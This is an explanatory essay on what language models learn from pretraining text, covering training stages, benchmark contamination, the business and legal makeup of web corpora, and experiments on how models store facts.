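# What Language Models Learn from Pretraining on Human Text, Including Professional and Institutional Knowledge

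## Kinds of knowledge and the ways to test for them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the network processes enormous numbers of web pages, books, academic papers and computer programs, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Much of that text concerns work, including accounting manuals, court rulings, management advice and arguments between programmers about a bug. Companies now give language models some of the same work, and it is unclear how much of what the models need for it comes from that text. This is hard to determine because "knowledge" covers several different things and because a finished product contains much besides the pretrained network.

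### Next-token prediction

Models process text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For a document of n tokens, pretraining lowers a quantity that researchers call the loss:

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to n

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given the preceding text. With natural logarithms, a token given a 40% chance adds 0.9 to the loss, and one given a 1% chance adds 4.6.

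The sentence "The supplier billed us for 400 boxes but the warehouse received 350, so before paying, the clerk asked for a ..." could grammatically continue with "refund", "receipt" or "sandwich". Anyone who has handled invoices expects "credit", as in credit note, which a supplier issues to reduce a bill, or perhaps "corrected". "Refund" is unlikely because the clerk hasn't paid yet. A model can predict sentences like this one well only if its weights reflect something about the order in which delivery, billing and payment happen.

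Remembering exact wording is of little use for predicting long sentences. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes a predictor that uses only counts from the training data. It divides the number of times a token followed an exact string by the number of times that string occurred. For a sentence as long as the one about the boxes, both counts are almost certainly zero, so a model has to use what many other sentences about short deliveries have in common. *PretrainRL* (2026) makes the strong claim that accurate prediction compels a model to learn grammar, meaning and fact. The model also inherits the imbalances of its training text, and *PretrainRL* attributes many of the false statements that models produce to the uneven frequency of facts.

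The pretraining loss rewards the likely continuation, which need not be the correct one. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that good textbooks print wrong answers to explain the mistakes. A model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be predicting well.

### From base model to deployed agent

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has had no training stage devoted to following instructions or finishing tasks. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full record of pretraining and the stages after it, for a family of models whose data and intermediate versions the Allen Institute for AI released. The smaller model, with 7 billion weights, trained first on 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data richer in maths, code and question-answering, and then on 50 billion more with many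 long documents. Post-training consisted of fine-tuning on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and the successful ones earn a reward.

Midtraining used under 2% of the tokens, yet it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average maths score from 23.5 to 59.8. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, rose only from 62.3 to 66.9. Similarly, between the first fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 66.2 to 78.1. Over the same period, its MMLU score rose from 85.3 to 86.4, and its score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 33.1 to 30.9. Models in this family seem to acquire broad factual knowledge early, though the later data was weighted towards maths and code, which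 would produce some of this pattern by itself.

The boundaries between training stages are also blurry. Chan and colleagues count midtraining as a late part of pretraining, and the Olmo team deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in its midtraining data. A "base model" may therefore already have been trained on much of what post-training teaches.

How much post-training adds is a live dispute. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and that later training only brings it out. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned this into something measurable. They define the complexity of a task T at score δ, given a model's weights θ, as the length of the shortest program P that reaches the score with the help of those weights:

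C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the reported programs are the shortest ones found. The unmodified base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 550 bytes, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. That seems too little information to teach arithmetic to a network that lacked it, so most of the ability must have been there already and needed the right elicitation, meaning the prompting, sampling or light training that brings out what a model can do.

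Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, got a result that looks like the opposite. They skipped pretraining and fine-tuned networks with random weights on worked solutions for about 100 billion tokens. The 14-billion-parameter network solved 51% of the competitive programming problems in one version of the LiveCodeBench test. An identical network with full pretraining and the same fine-tuning solved 60%. So post-training on that scale can build a skill without any pretraining.

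This weakens the hypothesis less than it first appears to. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can supply missing basic skills only if it runs about as long as pretraining did, which in effect makes it more pretraining. Hassid and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose subjects that require little knowledge of the world, so their results give no reason to think their programming network would know what a credit note is.

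An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps with tools. Developers put a scaffold, or harness, around the model: its standing instructions, its tools, its memory and the software that feeds results back. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro under one scaffold and 55.4% under another. But most such comparisons rest on single runs, and an agent's results vary from run to run. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds and then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed 13% of the outcomes, and so did rerunning the same one. The largest exception was a 14-point gap between scaffolds on one model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) likewise attributes 0.3% of the variance in success to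 the scaffold, against 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. On coding, then, the scaffold usually matters less than its reputation suggests. It may matter more for an agent that has to keep track of stock and old orders for months.

Documents that an agent finds during a task can matter far more. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their trials. A pass on those trials is almost no evidence of parametric knowledge, which is what a model can use from its weights alone.

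A model can also answer a test question correctly because the question or its answer was in the training data, a problem called contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment that let four base models keep writing past their answers, to see whether they would produce other test items that were not in their input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including the reference solutions. When leaked items earned no credit, its average over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The penalty is harsh because it also removes credit for items that a model could have solved without having seen them.

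*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), an audit of 47 models, found that contamination mostly raises all scores together. Rankings therefore mostly hold, but the inflated scores don't show how much a given model knows. Leaked test data also doesn't always raise a score. Ettinger and colleagues found the whole of GSM8K in their midtraining data, and the model scored better after they removed it, apparently because the leaked copies used a different format from the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that even an uncontaminated score is hard to interpret when nobody reports the scaffold or the effort put into elicitation.

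### Six kinds of knowledge in one invoice

Suppose that the bill for 400 boxes lands on a clerk's desk, and the clerk has to decide whether to approve it.

| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | In the case of the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | That something is so | A credit note lowers the amount the buyer owes |
| Procedural | How to do something | Comparing the order, the delivery record and the bill line by line, then holding back the money for 50 boxes |
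| Tacit | Skill or judgement that people use but seldom or never put into words | Sensing that something is off about the supplier's email with new bank details, and phoning before paying |
| Professional | The facts, rules, methods and standards that members of an occupation share | The accountant's rule for which month's books the cost belongs in |
| Institutional | How organisations work in general | Whoever ordered the boxes should not also approve the payment, and large sums need a senior signature |
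| Firm-specific | What only the members of one organisation know | This supplier always ships short in December and makes it up in January, and the plant manager has agreed to pay in full |

"Factual", "procedural" and "tacit" describe the form that knowledge takes, while the other three labels describe who shares it, so one item can carry two labels. The December arrangement is factual and firm-specific. Knowing how to raise it with the plant manager without causing offence is tacit and firm-specific. The distinction between institutional and firm-specific knowledge matters most for pretraining, because a published management textbook can explain approval limits, but the December arrangement is found only in a few people's emails and memories.

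"Tacit" has a second meaning that causes confusion. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense of rules that are not stated anywhere in the system but causally shape its behaviour. A model could acquire such rules about invoices from explicit manuals. Whether it can acquire the clerk's hunch about the email, which people rarely write down, is a separate question.

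### Five kinds of evidence

The most direct check is to look at the pretraining text. Counting the pages that explain credit notes, or measuring the share of a web corpus that deals with business, shows what a model had the chance to learn. If a subject is missing, the model probably did not learn it from pretraining. Finding the subject there proves little, however, since a model can train on a page a thousand times and retain nothing usable. Many developers also keep their data secret, so outsiders often cannot do this check.

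Researchers can instead question the model. This takes little effort, and a right answer shows that the model has the fact, provided the question did not leak into the training data. Wrong answers are harder to interpret. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that models hold more facts internally than they express, and documents an extreme case in which a model had the answer but would almost never produce it, however often the researchers sampled. Chan and colleagues raise a further problem with base models, whose output may not be an attempt at a correct answer. A model that can explain how to compare the order, delivery and bill may also still fail to carry out the comparison.

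Tracing identifies the training documents behind an output. One method is to count matching strings. Another is to use influence functions, which estimate how much an answer would change if a given document had been given more weight in training. These methods can suggest that an answer about short deliveries draws on many bookkeeping guides rather than a single copied passage. They cannot establish that the model needed those guides, because other documents might have taught it the same thing.

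Finding that out requires changing the training text and retraining. Madasu and Srivastava (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind in *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?* On 19 non-linguistic tasks, such as calculation and reasoning over strings of characters, pretrained models clearly beat comparable models without pretraining, even when the pretraining text was computer code or came from an artificial language. Reading the corpus could not have revealed this, and the result is a reason not to assume that every benefit of pretraining is a piece of content in the text. Researchers also vary the training text by training models only on text from before a chosen historical date. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at roughly $2.75 million, for 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Because retraining is so expensive, these experiments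 tend to use small models, and their results may not hold for large ones.

Testing the model on a work task comes closest to measuring what an employer cares about. The model gets the three documents and is scored on whether it pays the right amount. But the score reflects the whole system, including post-training, the scaffold and anything the model looked up, so a success does not show which part was responsible.

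### The question in dispute

Writing about work may not carry enough of the knowledge needed to do it. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing truths about it: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of a learner who watches a swimmer, hears from an instructor that this is a way to swim, and correctly believes it, but would still drown. Similarly, a clerk who had memorised the accounts manual might still be unable to do the accounts.

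Ryle's opponents reply that the learner knows the right truth, but not in a practical form. One of them, Pavese, compares the practical form to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest steps that a system can already execute. If so, a written procedure could be enough for a reader who can already perform every step in it. This reply fits office work better than swimming, because much of office work consists of reading, comparing, calculating and writing.

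Pretraining is also closer to inculcation than Ryle's contrast would suggest for learning from text. Rather than being told a truth once, the model predicts, token by token, how people applied a rule, got it wrong and corrected each other, across a vast number of worked examples and forum threads. The sceptic answers that people write down only part of what they do. A thread about a fraudulent invoice may record the question and the fix, but it seldom records what in the email made the clerk phone someone.

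The two sides expect different failures in the case of the 400 boxes. If models can learn enough from writing, a model that has the order, the delivery record and the bill should withhold payment for 50 boxes and make a mistake only over the December arrangement, which no outsider could know about. If they can't, the model will correctly explain how to compare the documents when asked, but then pay for all 400 boxes or send the money to the new bank account.

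## What a web corpus contains about business, law and management

A model can learn about short deliveries and credit notes in pretraining only if the training text covers them. Most of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the best-known cleaned versions of it came with no summary of their contents. To provide one, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built WebOrganizer. In *Organize the Web*, they used it to sort a corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and type of page.

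### How WebOrganizer labelled the pages

The corpus began as 1.64 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text. Using simple rules to filter out garbled or repetitive pages, then removing duplicates, cut it to 200 billion. Wettig and colleagues defined 24 topics, such as "Health", and 24 formats, such as "Tutorial". Each page gets one topic and one format, so a post about running a bakery has to count as either food or business.

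A large model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, produced the reference labels. It received each page's address and text, definitions of the categories and five worked examples, and it gave a probability for every category. The categories were shuffled each time because models tend to favour certain positions in a list. Running this model over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers trained two small classifiers, with 140 million parameters each, to copy its choices. The classifiers learned first from a million labels by a cheaper Llama model and then from 80,000 by the large one.

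The topic classifier matched Llama on 93.5% of test pages and the format classifier on 91.8%. In the worst categories, the figures were 87.1% and 80.5%. These figures slightly overstate how well the classifiers perform, since they cover only pages on which Llama was at least 75% confident. They also measure agreement with Llama rather than correctness. Even on these easier pages, Llama changed 2% of its own topic labels and 3% of its format labels when the researchers reshuffled the prompt. A category measured at 0.6% of the corpus could easily be somewhat larger or smaller.

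### Business text before and after filtering

"Finance & Business" is the third-largest topic, with 7.5% of the tokens, behind entertainment and politics. It covers human resources and corporate communication, but also taxes, insurance, marketing and credit cards, so a page comparing credit cards counts as much as one about running a disciplinary hearing. Some writing about work is classified under other topics. Training and certification belong to "Education & Jobs", logistics to "Transportation", and manufacturing and construction to "Industrial", which has 1.7% of the corpus.

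Developers rarely train on a corpus like this as it stands. Many apply a quality filter, which scores each page and keeps those with the highest scores. The FineWeb-Edu filter scores pages for educational value, and DCLM-fasttext gives higher scores to pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. Wettig and colleagues measured how each filter changed the proportions.

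They also searched for the proportions that would suit particular tests. For topics, they trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures, then fitted a statistical model that uses only the mixture to predict how well a network will predict the correct answers to a test such as MMLU. They then looked for the mixture with the best predicted result, and did the same for formats.

| Share of tokens (%) | Corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext | Mixture optimised for MMLU |
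|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance & Business | 7.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Crime & Law | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Education & Jobs | 5.5 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Science & Technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 | 26.3 |
| Tutorials | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Organisational news | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Customer support | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Legal notices | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Personal blogs are the largest format in the corpus, at 22.9%, followed by product pages at 11.5%. Organisational news consists of press releases and company blogs, and legal notices are mostly terms of service, privacy policies and licences. Documentation, which is technical writing for developers and experts, makes up 0.6%.

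FineWeb-Edu halves the business share, and the MMLU mixture cuts it by more than half. Questions on management, marketing and accounting are only a small part of MMLU. The search raised science to 6.4 times its natural share, just under the researchers' ceiling of 6.5. *CuraWeb* (2026) sorted 50 million documents from each of several corpora into its own subject categories and found the same pattern. Three categories make up 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu, leaving smaller shares for law, business and entertainment.

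Losing half the business text may do little harm. A filter that removes loan adverts and keeps bookkeeping lessons could improve what a model learns about business. FineWeb-Edu may do something like this, since the share of tutorials nearly doubled, but the topic shares don't show which business pages it dropped.

Some developers adjust their training data to include more professional and industry text. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) describes a model for enterprise use. Its developers ran a subject classifier over samples of web text and found mostly advertising, lifestyle news, entertainment and sport. They cut the low-value news and advertising and raised the share of finance, law, manufacturing and healthcare.

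The cruder cleaning rules that come before quality filters can also remove valuable text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates that the usual rules would have deleted 80–88% of the tokens in web pages on science, code and maths, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. Beam's developers gave those subjects their own filters. A page of tariff tables or ledger entries might also fail the usual rules because it looks so different from ordinary prose.

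### An estimate for business tutorials

Finance & Business makes up 7.5% of 200 billion tokens, which is 15 billion. For the clerk with the invoice, the most useful part would be pages that explain how to do something. If topic and format were independent, the share of business tutorials would be:

7.5% × 3.6% = 0.27%, or 540 million tokens

That is roughly as much text as 5,000 full-length business books.

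Topic and format are close to independent on average. Wettig and colleagues report a normalised mutual information of about 0.10 between them, on a scale where 0 means the labels are unrelated and 1 means either label determines the other. Individual pairs can still differ greatly from the average. For instance, documentation is concentrated in software development. The "Tutorial" format also includes cooking recipes and home repairs, so its business share is probably below average.

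For a single topic T and format F, the researchers used this measure:

NPMI = log[ p(T,F) / (p(T) p(F)) ] ÷ log[ 1 / p(T,F) ]

A score of 0 again means independence, and most of the 576 pairs score close to 0. But even a small score can greatly change the estimated share of a small category. If business tutorials scored −0.1, their share would be 0.14%, or 280 million tokens. At +0.1, it would be 0.46%, or about 920 million. The estimate of 540 million could therefore be wrong by a factor of two even if the pair looks almost independent.

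Readers can check the estimate because the annotated data is public. WebOrganizer's *Corpus-200B* includes a topic, a format and a token count for every document, plus statistics on how often the labels occur together. Adding up the tokens of all pages with both labels would give the joint figure based on the classifiers' labels. Wettig and colleagues also offer an online explorer that shows the formats within each topic, and they warn that some labels may be wrong.

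### From The Pile to company filings

Before developers relied so heavily on web crawls, they often built corpora from named sources, which makes the contents easier to see. The classic example is *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), an 825 GiB English collection of 22 datasets. Filtered Common Crawl pages made up only 18.11% of the mixture, while full-text medical papers from PubMed Central made up 14.40%, court opinions 6.12% and the background sections of US patents 3.65%. These are shares of bytes, and they include deliberate repetition. PubMed Central was about 11% of the raw text, but the mixture included it twice.

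The Pile had no dataset for management. The closest thing to a record of office life was the Enron emails, which made up 0.14% of the mixture. Enron was an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 amid an accounting scandal, and a federal regulator made its employees' messages public during an investigation. Based on the average length that Gao and colleagues report, the Enron dataset holds about half a million emails.

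Gao and colleagues included the Enron emails in the Pile to help models learn the form of email, which was otherwise mostly missing from the dataset. The emails also contain a rarer kind of writing, by people trying to get work done with no public audience in mind. But they come from one company in one industry, a quarter of a century ago, and they leave out the phone calls and meetings they mention. A model could learn from them how people chase a late payment by email, but it would have little basis for judging which of those habits were peculiar to Enron.

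Open corpora released since the Pile contain much more government text and far fewer modern books. About 12% of the Pile came from Books3, a collection of fiction and non-fiction copied from a private file-sharing site. Books3 was later taken down after a copyright complaint. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) notes that the overwhelming majority of books are still in copyright. The openly usable ones, such as 130,000 digitised by the Library of Congress, are mostly old. An office manual from 1910 explains ledgers and carbon copies, so it is a poor guide to a modern accounts department, though it is useful to researchers who want a model without knowledge of anything after 1930.

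Government documents are easier to use. Works of the US federal government carry no copyright, and *MixtureVitae* (2025) argues that other governments' websites also pose a lower legal risk, because a free training dataset doesn't compete with the government's own use of them. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest of the open collections, with about 2 trillion tokens. A fifth of these, 407 billion, come from legal, financial and administrative documents. The financial documents make up 23 billion tokens and include over 1.36 million PDF files from the French markets regulator and the World Trade Organization.

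Similar material runs through several other recent collections:

- *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) has patents, court opinions, regulations and parliamentary records, and recommends such text for its "formal argumentation, legal reasoning, and procedural language".
- Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, released 132 million mostly legal and government documents. They added contract-drafting exercises and a sample of more than 400,000 PDF, Word, Excel and PowerPoint files.
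- *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a collection for training a Dutch model that also holds far larger amounts of English text and code, has 2.8 billion Dutch tokens of government announcements, 2.6 billion of released government documents and 1.3 billion of parliamentary papers.

The main addition for business is *BeanCounter* (Wang and Levy, 2024), a corpus of company filings. Companies that sell securities to the American public must file reports with a federal regulator, which posts them online. Wang and Levy extracted 159 billion tokens from these filings, or 111 billion after removing duplicates. That is over seven times the business text in WebOrganizer's corpus. Annual reports, quarterly reports, notices of major events and registration statements for investment funds are the four largest types of filing and together supply 43.7% of the tokens. Attachments, which earlier collections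 had usually skipped, account for 29% of all tokens.

Ordinary web crawls miss most of this writing. Less than 0.1% of *BeanCounter* appears in C4, an older dataset made from Common Crawl. Langlais and colleagues found that under 2% of the pages from the 1,000 largest websites in FineWeb overlapped with their own corpus. They call this the "open data paradox": much openly licensed material is hard to find online, and crawlers tend to collect web pages but not PDFs. WebOrganizer's 7.5% describes only crawled pages, so it could badly understate how much business writing is available to a developer who looks elsewhere.

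### The missing management corpus

The blog post *What will most likely happen when companies replace managers with AI* (2026) argues that published training mixtures have dedicated sources for code, medicine and law but none for management. It adds that no published study has tried to measure management's share.

The first claim fits the Pile and the later corpora described above. *BeanCounter* is the most likely exception, but it consists of what companies tell investors and regulators. A notice of a new chief executive contains little about how the board chose between the candidates, and a quarterly report contains even less about how a warehouse manager settles an argument over shifts.

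The second claim may be true, but management's share would be easy to measure. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a dataset of 24 trillion tokens from the company Essential AI, is better suited to this than WebOrganizer, which puts human resources in the same category as credit cards. Each of its 23.6 billion documents has a subject code modelled on the Dewey Decimal System, with up to three levels, such as science, then mathematics, then algebra. Dewey's number for general management is 658, and counting the documents with the equivalent code would give a first measurement.

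The lack of a dedicated corpus is only weak evidence that models know little about management. The Pile had no cookery dataset either, though the web is full of recipes. Developers build a separate dataset for a field when somebody has already gathered its texts in one place, in bulk and with clear legal terms, as PubMed Central has done for medicine and the Free Law Project for court opinions. Writing about management is scattered across blogs, books and company websites, but even according to the blog post, models have almost certainly read plenty of it.

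### Which records of work become public

The sceptic points out that people don't write down everything they know, and much of what they do write down is never made public. Text about work becomes public when somebody has a reason to publish it. Software companies publish manuals to help customers use their products, and they publish explanations of failures, called post-mortems, to win back trust. Courts publish rulings so that other courts can follow them. Securities law requires companies to file reports. Hardly anyone has a comparable reason to publish internal emails, minutes, early drafts or rejected options, and doing so might help a competitor or an opposing lawyer.

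American Airlines attached a credit agreement to its annual report for 2016. A model trained on the agreement can learn what such contracts contain and how lawyers word them. The other banks' offers, the marked-up drafts and any debate about whether to borrow at all would show how people reach a decision, but these normally stay private. Wang and Levy argue that filings are unusually factual because executives must certify them and companies are liable for false statements. That seems right, but the same liability also leads companies to write cautious, polished prose that reveals little about their internal disagreements.

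The private business correspondence that becomes public is skewed towards disputes and failures. If the dispute over the 400 boxes reached court, a judge might quote the emails between the buyer and the supplier. If they settled it by phone, as usually happens, there would be no public record. Enron's messages are available only because the company collapsed.

Governments and open-source software projects publish more of their internal discussions than companies usually do. Parliaments debate in public, and open-government laws can make internal memos and emails public. Open-source programmers argue about rejected designs in public forums and chat rooms. Chat logs from channels about Ubuntu, a free operating system, made up 0.88% of the Pile, six times the share of the Enron emails. A model may therefore have seen far more of how programmers make decisions than of how purchasing departments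 do, which would matter to anyone using it as an agent in a purchasing department.

### What a topic's share can predict

It is hard to infer how much a model knows about business from the 7.5%, partly because nobody outside the leading companies knows what their models train on. *Essential-Web v1.0* notes that even developers who release their models' weights rarely disclose the composition of their training data. Leading companies may also have partnerships that give them data that isn't public. *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* (2025) describes a finance model whose extra pretraining drew partly on institutional research, market feeds and detailed financial statements that its developers obtained through such partnerships.

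The absolute amount of text may also matter more than the percentage. Langlais and colleagues give a range of 14 to 36 trillion training tokens for recent models with published figures. At 15 trillion, WebOrganizer's original proportions would mean 1.1 trillion tokens on finance and business, and FineWeb-Edu's would mean about 550 billion. Even the smaller amount is far more than any accountant could read, although much of it would repeat the same basic points.

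A model's skill in a subject can be only loosely connected to that subject's share of the training data. Maths, for example, makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, according to *Essential-Web v1.0*. The paper reports an experiment in which researchers trained a 2.3-billion-parameter model on general web text, then gave it 80 billion more tokens from one of several datasets. With more general text, the model solved 4.8% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. With FineMath 3+, a 32-billion-token maths dataset repeated to fill the 80 billion, it solved 26.4%. With a maths dataset of almost the same size selected from MegaMath Web, it solved only 9.8%. Both maths datasets improved the score, but the choice of pages mattered more than the increased share of maths.

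WebOrganizer's experiments also suggest that a mixture can only be good for a particular test. On MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, models with a billion parameters scored 30.3% after training on the unfiltered corpus and 34.3% after training on text selected by the FineWeb-Edu filter. Matching only the filtered text's proportions of topics and formats, with random pages within each, achieved 73% of that gain. Much of the filter's measure of quality is therefore a preference for certain topics and formats. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, the same filter lowered the score from 57.5% to 56.0%. The mixture optimised for HellaSwag kept business text at 6.8%.

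None of the nine tests in that comparison asked a model to carry out office work, so the results don't show that business text is useless for it. More direct evidence comes from Wang and Levy, who continued pretraining two models on company filings and found that both improved on financial tasks. More business text can therefore help, at least when the text and the tasks are both about finance. None of these experiments varied the amount of writing about management, and we can't infer its value from the figures for maths or finance.

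## How facts are stored: models trained on invented biographies

Whether a model can answer a question about credit notes depends on how many pages discuss them and how those pages are worded. The clearest evidence comes from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who train small models on text they generate themselves. Part 3.1 of their series *Physics of Language Models* (2023) uses biographies of invented people.

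### One wording or many

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people. A program picked each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, and each person worked in the city where their employer had its headquarters. The program wrote six sentences about each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

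Inventing the people removes contamination, because the researchers know every sentence about Anya that the model has processed. For a real person such as Abraham Lincoln, deleting the quiz questions from the training data wouldn't be enough, since a version in French or in bad grammar might remain. The researchers also know that the model can't predict Anya's employer from her degree, because the program chose the two independently.

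The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people, such as which company Anya worked for, and tested it on the other half. The fine-tuning shows the model how to answer questions, but the answers in the test can come only from the biographies.

With one biography per person, the model memorised the text almost perfectly. Given a biography up to the point where a detail begins, it predicted the first token of that detail over 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions. A network more than five times as large also failed after 1,350 passes over the biographies, whatever fine-tuning settings the researchers tried. Varying the text worked far better:

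| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the details always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five different wordings, always in the same order | 41% |
| Five different wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the trained networks and fitted simple classifiers to their internal activity at different points in a biography. In the model trained on single biographies, the classifier's accuracy in identifying the employer was about 2% until the word just before the employer's name, where it rose to nearly 100%. The model had apparently tied the employer to all the details that came before it, while a question contains only the person's name. In the model trained on five shuffled versions of each biography, the classifier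 could identify the employer almost as soon as the person's name had appeared. This explanation also fits the result for the birth date, which always came straight after the name in the single biographies and was the one detail that model could often retrieve, at 33%.

The 9.7% figure probably understates the accuracy of models trained on the web, where questions and answers appear alongside ordinary prose. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into pretraining, accuracy on the other half rose to 86.6%, even though each person had only one biography. They also tried adding 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and fine-tuning only on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies hadn't changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't have this effect, so the extra material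 has to resemble the facts it is meant to support.

### Retrieving a fact and using it

Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* began with models that could state almost everyone's birth date. The researchers fine-tuned them to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. After examples from 10,000 people, a model got 75.9% right, where guessing would give 50%. It got 94.2% right if it first wrote down the month. On a harder task, ranking two people's degree subjects on an arbitrary scale, the model did little better than chance unless it named the subjects first. When it did, it got 99.6% right with 50,000 people in the training set. Most leading models now reason in writing before they answer, which avoids much of this difficulty.

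Recalling a name from a person's details was even harder. Models that had always read the name first scored close to zero when asked who had a given birth date, university and employer, even when the biographies were varied. Accuracy improved only when the training text put the details before the name. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li found the same asymmetry in GPT-4. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it could supply the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time.

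### Two bits per parameter

Because a program chose the details at random, it is possible to calculate how much information the biographies contain. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, from 2024, multiplies together the options for a person's pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer:

S₀ = 2 × (12 × 28 × 200) × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁴

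The base-2 logarithm of S₀ is 47.6, so each person's details amount to 47.6 bits. The working city adds nothing, since it follows from the employer. If a dataset has N = 10 million people whose names are drawn from N₀ = 160 million possible names, the names add log₂(160/10) = 4 bits per person. The total is then 51.6 bits per person, or 516 million bits for the whole dataset.

A model may have learned only part of this. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore subtract what it still gets wrong, using its loss on the names (p₁) and on the details (p₂), and divide by its number of parameters, P:

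R = N × [log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] ÷ P

For a perfect model, p₁ is the natural logarithm of N and p₂ is zero, so R equals the 516 million bits divided by P. Across networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters, the best value of R was about 2 when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and it never exceeded 2.3. At R = 2, storing the 10 million biographies would take about 258 million parameters. With only 100 presentations, R fell to about 1, so storing the same biographies would take about twice as many parameters.

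At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li think this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined, but they are guessing that those 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits, and extrapolating from much smaller networks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites the figure alongside a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter by Morris and colleagues, who measured memorisation differently. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters.

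Lack of space is unlikely to keep a model from learning an occupation's rules. If each rule took 50 bits, about as much as one invented person, a model with a capacity of 14 billion bits could hold 280 million rules. Competition from other text is a more serious problem. When the training data had seven junk tokens for every useful one, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without the junk. With 1,000 presentations of each fact, the loss was only 1.3-fold. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful document, much as a web address might identify a page from Wikipedia, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold, because the models learned to favor marked text without being told to.

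### How facts build up and fade

The invented biographies made up the whole training set, whereas a real fact about invoices appears only occasionally among trillions of other tokens. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied how models learn such scattered facts by adding passages about fictional things, such as a government of Mars, to the training data of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3. They resumed training from saved versions of the models, inserted each passage either once or ten times, 100 steps apart, and measured the probability the model gave to the right words after every step.

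Each time a model trained on a passage, the probability jumped, and then it sank again as training moved on to other text. A fact became available only if the jumps added up faster than they faded. Chang and colleagues call the fading a power law, though the formula they fitted is a straight line against the logarithm of time:

change in share retained ≈ −a × log(t₂ / t₁)

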